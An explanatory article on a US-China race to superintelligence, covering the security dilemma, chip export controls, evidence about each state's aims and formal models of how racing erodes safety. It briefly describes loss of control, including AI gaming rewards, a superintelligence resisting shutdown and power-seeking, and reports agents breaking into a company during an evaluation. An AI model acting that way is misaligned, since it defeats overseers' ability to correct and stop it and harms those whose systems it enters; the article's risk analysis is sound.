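# The race to superintelligence between rival states: cybersecurity and geopolitical risks

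## What is a race to superintelligence, and why would a state enter one?

A race to superintelligence is a contest between states to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. The main contestants are the United States and China, although private companies do most of the building. People who urge such a race, and many who oppose it, think that the first state to own such a system might be able to dominate all the others. A government that agrees has a reason to hurry, and also to spy on, sabotage or even attack a rival that seems to be ahead.

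### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes ASI as still a theoretical possibility and cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

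An AI model learns from data during training, and what it learns is stored as a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres. The capacity of these chips, called computing power, limits how large a model developers can train, how many copies they can run at once and how many experiments they can try.

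An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage may have begun, since AI coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new models.

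### The security dilemma and preventive war

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to dominate anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce agreements, so each has to look after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes could also raid a coast or cut off another country's colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that it was aimed at Britain, but he pointed out that the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

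In Jervis's account, the strength of the dilemma depends above all on how badly a state fares if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Whether the United States could do so was the central question in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Jervis wrote that the worst consequence of misplaced trust is the loss of sovereignty, which a government would expect if it believed that a rival's superintelligence could dominate it.

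A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the state thinks is imminent. The state reasons that fighting now, on tolerable terms, is better than submitting later. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have gone to war for this reason when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that either superpower would do so lightly over AI, because both have nuclear weapons and because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Yet the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might accept it again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the temptation to start a preventive war is greater if the leading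 state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

### How a lead could turn into dominance

The central idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes in detail how a state might gain one.

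In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner pointed out that AI research happens on computers, so an AI system could take it over without robots or laboratories. With the chips he expected to exist by 2027, a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at many times human speed. Better algorithms were already making AI about three times more efficient each year, or ten times (one "order of magnitude") every two years. Aschenbrenner supposed that the AI workforce would make this progress ten times faster. A decade of progress would then fit into one year and make AI about 100,000 times more efficient, which he thought was enough to go from AGI to superintelligence.

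The same researchers could then turn to weapons and industry. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military invention in less than a decade. Automated factories would raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and produce billions of drones. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

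The lead would last because it would grow. The state in front would have better AI systems for doing AI research, and these would build better successors while its rival was still working with weaker systems. Aschenbrenner argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones, and a state that fell months behind might never catch up.

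Each step has difficulties, and Aschenbrenner concedes several. He considers computing power the most serious, because a million times more researchers would still share the same chips for their experiments. He replies that they would choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes, and so could get at least ten times as much out of each chip. He calls an objection from his friend James Bradbury perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Bradbury points out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but add little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that more researchers do not automatically mean faster progress. The tenfold figure is a judgement about how these factors balance, and nobody has measured it.

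### The case for racing

If a decisive advantage is possible, it matters who gets it. Aschenbrenner's chief fear is that a dictator will. Past dictatorships were never permanent, because soldiers could mutiny, subjects could rebel and rivals could plot. A ruler with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that always obey, and could use AI to check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner prefers a democratic winner because he wants to keep the means of correcting mistakes. He does not claim that democracies hold the right values, and says he does not know what those values are. He admits that the Chinese Communist Party might use such power responsibly, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on that.

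His other argument, which is harder for opponents of racing to dismiss, is that a long lead would make development safer. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be dangerous, with developers struggling to control systems smarter than they are. A state two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were safe, but a state two months ahead could not. He thinks a treaty to allow time for safety work would be too unstable, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by secretly racing ahead. So he wants the democracies to build a long lead, use part of it for safety work and then use their strength to impose rules on everyone else.

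Advocates of racing can also argue that AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, which is a reason to want it sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also report the view that researchers can only learn to control advanced AI by working with it, so delay would do little to improve safety. They describe the states' choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

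In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a version of this case in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the project that built the first atomic bombs, to race to and acquire AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The report's definition of AGI begins with systems as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, but ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Building the second kind of system would be a much larger undertaking than building the first.

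Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan for a safe lead requires several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It would also need leaders willing to use their lead to work on safety, a political choice that a technical advantage doesn't guarantee. An American monopoly could also serve a would-be dictator at home. Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's dated predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds him less convincing on what governments and coalitions would do than on computing and energy.

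### Doubts that a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon, and ask whether reaching it first would give a state power over its rivals. They divide AI progress into capability levels and suggest that a state may need to be many levels ahead of a rival to overpower it. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that some level gives its holder power over every state below it, even one just a level behind.

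A state could find it hard to gain a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or try to steal the leader's model weights or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might still produce a long lead if each improvement in algorithms led quickly to the next, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat as an open question. But they add that developers are most likely to lose control of an explosion if it is very fast, which would leave their state with no advantage to use.

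Other sceptics doubt that an invention can be put to military use quickly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on, studied earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread through the whole economy) and think it unlikely that a lead in AI would quickly bring military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, which have to be built. Rendall and colleagues report a similar point from James Fearon and Paul Scharre, that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production, and people then have to learn to use it.

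This weakens the comparison with the Gulf War, where the coalition's advantage lay in weapons that factories had already built and crews had already trained with. A lead in research doesn't give a state such weapons until industry can produce them, and Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories to close that gap. He also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, which would need no factories. The argument for slow diffusion is much weaker in that case, because software spreads in hours. How decisive a short lead would be may therefore depend largely on how much damage a cyberattack can do to a well-defended state.

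Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbers to show the effect of their doubts. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, first as advocates of racing see it, then with the dangers of a mutual race included, and finally with the doubts about a decisive advantage also included. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for the state | Advocates' view | Dangers counted | Doubts counted too |
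|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races, it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a state that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is true only of strict dominance, since in the table racing never leaves the state worse off and leaves it better off if the rival races. Their case against racing also needs the claim that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race, which a table of fixed choices cannot show. If they are right, the realistic alternative to mutual restraint is that both states race, the outcome worth 1.

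### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues divide the risks of a race into three kinds. One is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that China could compete. He expected power for data centres to run short, and in the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. If an American sprint prompted China to race too, China could win, which is the outcome the sprint was meant to prevent.

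A race could also lead to war. It would hasten the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also make military strength harder to judge, because tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, whereas planes and missiles can be counted. Two rival governments might each conclude that they would win. Or one might conclude that it was about to fall behind for good, which is the classic motive for preventive war.

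Both of these have precedents in earlier arms races, but loss of control does not. It means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that they want, but a reward is only a stand-in for the real aim, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm people without malice, by taking resources they need. It would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it could achieve little once switched off. It is uncertain whether such a system would arise. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. In the survey of the same year, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least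 an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

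## Are the United States and China running such a race now?

The United States and China plainly compete in AI. It is less clear whether either government is trying to build superintelligence, or acts as if the first to build it would win everything. A government may want its companies to outsell a rival's without thinking about superintelligence at all, or it may want superintelligence but expect a country that gets there a year later to do nearly as well. The pressure to cut corners or strike first is greatest when a government wants superintelligence and believes that coming second means defeat.

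### American aims

The Trump administration wrote in the first line of its AI Action Plan (July 2025) that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has also said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares this attitude to that of the Cold War, and describes a government that believes the race has one finish line and one winner.

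The Trump administration's policies fit an economic contest rather than a race to superintelligence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan's main measures are to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and have the government, above all the Defense Department, buy more AI. David Sacks, who was Trump's "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting this stack, the whole package of chips, data storage and models, as the administration's new priority. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic idea of winning to a race to secure oil, and contrasts it with preparing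 for a war fought with AI weapons. A country can lose market share and win it back, so reaching a given level of AI first would not settle an economic contest.

Officials under President Biden came closer to believing that the race is winner-take-all. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the belief spread among them that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Axios wrote in January 2025 that these officials privately explained every move as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

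The administration's aims are harder to judge because it now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Commerce Department, for example, uses "American super intelligence technology" to mean chips that are already on sale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, speaks of American leadership in the race for super intelligence, but he may mean only leadership in AI.

Private companies pursue AGI much more openly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says American firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI. Washington helps them with permits and contracts, but Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

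### Controls on chips

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions that could lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. A government that held both assumptions would try hard to keep advanced chips from its rival, but the United States has done so only some of the time.

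The Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of advanced models for the first time. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported.

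Trump's officials then loosened several controls. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It kept the older controls on China and warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies.

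The largest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Under the rule, an exporter may ship China at most half as much of a product as it ships to US customers, and it must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American buyers. The cap applies to each product separately, so it matters less to China as American buyers move to newer chips that China can't get.

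Rendall and colleagues take the permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Sacks's reason for selling was that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every incentive to make its own. That argument makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, but it would be strange coming from someone who expected the contest to end within a few years and computing power to decide it.

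Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the controls covered chips sent to about 40 countries, and chips sold anywhere to a company headquartered in China. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already one of the top cloud customers of Oracle and Google.

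On 16 November 2026 the bureau tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, in force since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or any of about 20 other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced ones. The rule can also cover chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exporters also need licences for shipments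 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

China objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and acting against understandings the two countries had reached. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, so their reports are good evidence of its official position but not of what it will do.

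The new rule is the Trump administration's most significant step so far to control AI exports, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it does not ban American chips. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, and computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops and social media, needs no licence. The rule also permanently repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A government that thought it was close to a decisive superintelligence would probably want to control the weights more tightly than anything else.

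Domestic politics may partly explain the timing of the new rule. The House had passed its own bill on remote access in January. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign the week before.

Other states can supply, host or regulate AI, but few can hope to lead in it. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) concludes that Britain "cannot outcompete China" and should look for ways to work with it on AI safety. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are spending their capital on their own AI industries, as the Middle East Institute describes, but the UAE now needs American licences for advanced chips. Taiwan makes a large share of those chips, which gives it influence and also makes it a possible cause of war. Malaysia has land and power for data centres,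 but Commerce has warned that it may impose import restrictions if evasion is tolerated. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) expects many governments to keep hedging between the two powers, as they have for decades. The November rule makes hedging riskier, because a data centre that serves many Chinese customers may lose its supply of American chips.

### Chinese aims

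In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that year. The government's most comprehensive current blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not refer to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is about using AI across industries, most urgently to raise growth and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise that China will "explore development paths" for it.

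China's main economic planning body, writing in *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that spread slowly through an economy. The Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single powerful machine. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little sign in China of the American story that one laboratory will reach AGI and open a new era for humanity.

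The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has set out a roadmap to superintelligence. China's foreign ministry has rejected calls to slow AI development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two further signs of how seriously China takes AI: the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in investment, and Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. A state could take both steps to pursue superintelligence, but it could also take them for any industry it considered important.

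Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American companies expect to get there by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they persuaded the government, China might spend heavily on robots and fall further behind in language models without giving up on AGI.

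Transformer emphasises that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise control of China's computing power, which the article calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort to build AGI at scale. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project. But the United States has not centralised its computing power either, and its companies are still pursuing AGI. A country can race through private firms while its government concentrates on economic growth.

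The evidence also does not show how far China's approach reflects its goals rather than its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, scarcity partly explains why they chose to build cheap, widely useful models. The same companies might choose differently if American sales or Chinese production made chips plentiful. China's public plans were written while chips were scarce, so they give little indication of whether the government would support that change.

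### The size of the gap

When DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sacks took it as proof that the race was very close. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks between the leading models and those behind them at 4 to 7 months.

Such a lag measures how long the followers take to match the leaders' result. It leaves out unreleased models and covers one type of task, and a model that is strong at hacking may be weak at research. It also does not show how the followers caught up, which matters because American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models' outputs. A follower that depends on copying can stay a few months behind for years and still be unable to take the lead.

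A lag of a few months gives the leading country a modest commercial advantage if AI keeps improving at a steady rate, but could give it a decisive one in a fast intelligence explosion. People can therefore cite the same measurement to argue either that China is dangerously close or that America is safely ahead.

The funding gap looks wider. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This comparison understates Chinese spending, since Zhipu is a start-up and much of China's capacity belongs to giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance. DeepSeek's founder has said that money is not the obstacle. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

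A country short of chips can have a best model nearly as good as its rival's and still be able to do far less AI work. If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of work they can do may matter more than the quality of the best model. But a count of the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Patel estimated in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The November rule could widen the gap in usable computing power without changing the number of chips in China.

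### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the view that the two countries are racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the idea of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term developmental goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. On his account, only American companies are trying to win such a race.

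"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), a paper he wrote with Shakeel Hashim and two others, examines who spread the story. One of its co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which is based on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing told voters that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and uses it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

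Defence contractors had similar reasons to raise the alarm. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as American advocates of more missiles did in the late 1950s.

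This shows that many people profit from the story, which is a reason to check it but does not make it false. Some of those who tell it also believe it, as Transformer accepts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for tighter chip controls because he thinks China could overtake America "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has as large a financial interest in looser controls. The strongest evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is the content of China's plans and budgets, which is public and can change.

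Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, criticises the race on other grounds in "A Costly Illusion of Control" (2025). Rendall and colleagues draw on his essay to argue that an American victory is not guaranteed, that China does not obviously behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson likewise argue that the contest with China is not a race and that a race would not be worth running.

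Others see a real contest that is getting worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which America takes harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI, and a cornered China looks for ways to pressure America in return, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In this account, the contest can escalate even if neither country is aiming at superintelligence, as long as each government sees the other's technology as a threat. The exchange over the November rule suggests that they do.

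This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's own warning that the fiction is dangerous because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Essays that the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published in June make the same point. Phenomenal World judges that Biden's chip controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a political effect at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which took place just as Washington released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chinese officials who read that line cannot be sure whether Washington wants market share or a decisive advantage. If they prepare for the second, Americans will have better evidence of a race than they had when they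 began talking about one.

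## Does competition make developers and states accept more danger?

A race makes loss of control more likely if developers give up safety to go faster. Safety work takes time, because a developer has to test a model, release it in stages and fix the faults that turn up. It also occupies researchers and chips that could be improving the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI systems lasts half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Racing has this drawback even if researchers need advanced systems to study.

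Tests are also less useful in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to control. Tests can show that the developer is close to the limit, but this only helps if it can then stop despite pressure from rivals.

### A model of the race

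Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety rational competitors would give up. Their model, which appeared in a journal in 2016, has several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It uses these quantities:

- Capability (*c*) is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
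- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, since only the winner's AI is used. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0 whoever causes it. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

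A team with no rivals would choose complete safety. If there are rivals and every team's capability is public, the result depends on *Δ*, the capability gap between the two best teams. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In this equilibrium, the leading team wins with a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1.

Suppose that the leader's capability is 0.9, its rival's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5. The gap in capability is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The rival chooses a safety level of 0.2. Both teams then score 0.5 (capability minus safety), and the leader wins the tie because it is more capable. The rival's expected payoff is 0.2, because it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome that it values at 0.5. It could win by cutting its safety below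 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be less than 0.2. The leader would lose if it took any more care.

Both teams would do better with complete safety. The leader would still win, there would be no danger, and the payoffs would rise from 0.4 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.5. But the rival could then overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader would have to respond, and each cut would lead to another until the payoffs were back at 0.4 and 0.2.

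The formula gives these chances of disaster for other gaps and levels of enmity:

| Leader's gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability or enmity on such a scale. The table does show how much the results depend on enmity. The name is slightly misleading, because enmity in the model compares what a team loses if a rival wins safely with what it loses in a disaster. Take a government that values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and human extinction at −9. Its enmity is only 0.1, however much it hates its rival, and with a gap of 0.2 it would choose complete safety. Danger in the model is therefore greatest when leaders think defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt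 and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous it is to skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even careful developers may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may go ahead first. A team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than the formula predicts, and its rivals will have to respond.

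### Why it can be worse to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

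A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities is cautious, because it can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only risk disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. A reckless team is then unlikely to win, because that happens only when both teams are weak. But if capabilities are public, even a very strong team will cut corners when it sees a rival close behind.

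Openness can still reduce the risk when rivals are not very hostile and capability matters little. For example, if enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when everything is public. More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability.

The finding is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable a system is, but not to keep safety methods secret. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity, and they concede that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. The United States and China are probably closest to the case where capabilities are public, since companies release models that anyone can test, though unreleased models are an important exception.

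### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a state with a lower score win sometimes. They add a quantity called decisiveness (*m*), which sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

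*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has more reason to give up safety for speed when speed is likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. A state that learns its rival's capability may take fewer risks if the two are far apart, or more if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, at which point a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

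They expect early research to be less decisive because nobody yet knows what will work. Believing that progress will be rapid and certain can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is wrong. Their 2023 example of such a belief was the excitement about large language models, but that example looks weaker after the progress since then. A government that expects an intelligence explosion would think the race very decisive, because it would expect a small lead to soon become a large one.

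Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care and the risk rises. This assumption probably fits AI better than the original one, because a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The risk also rises if one state minds disasters less than the other, because the more careful state cuts its own safety to keep up.

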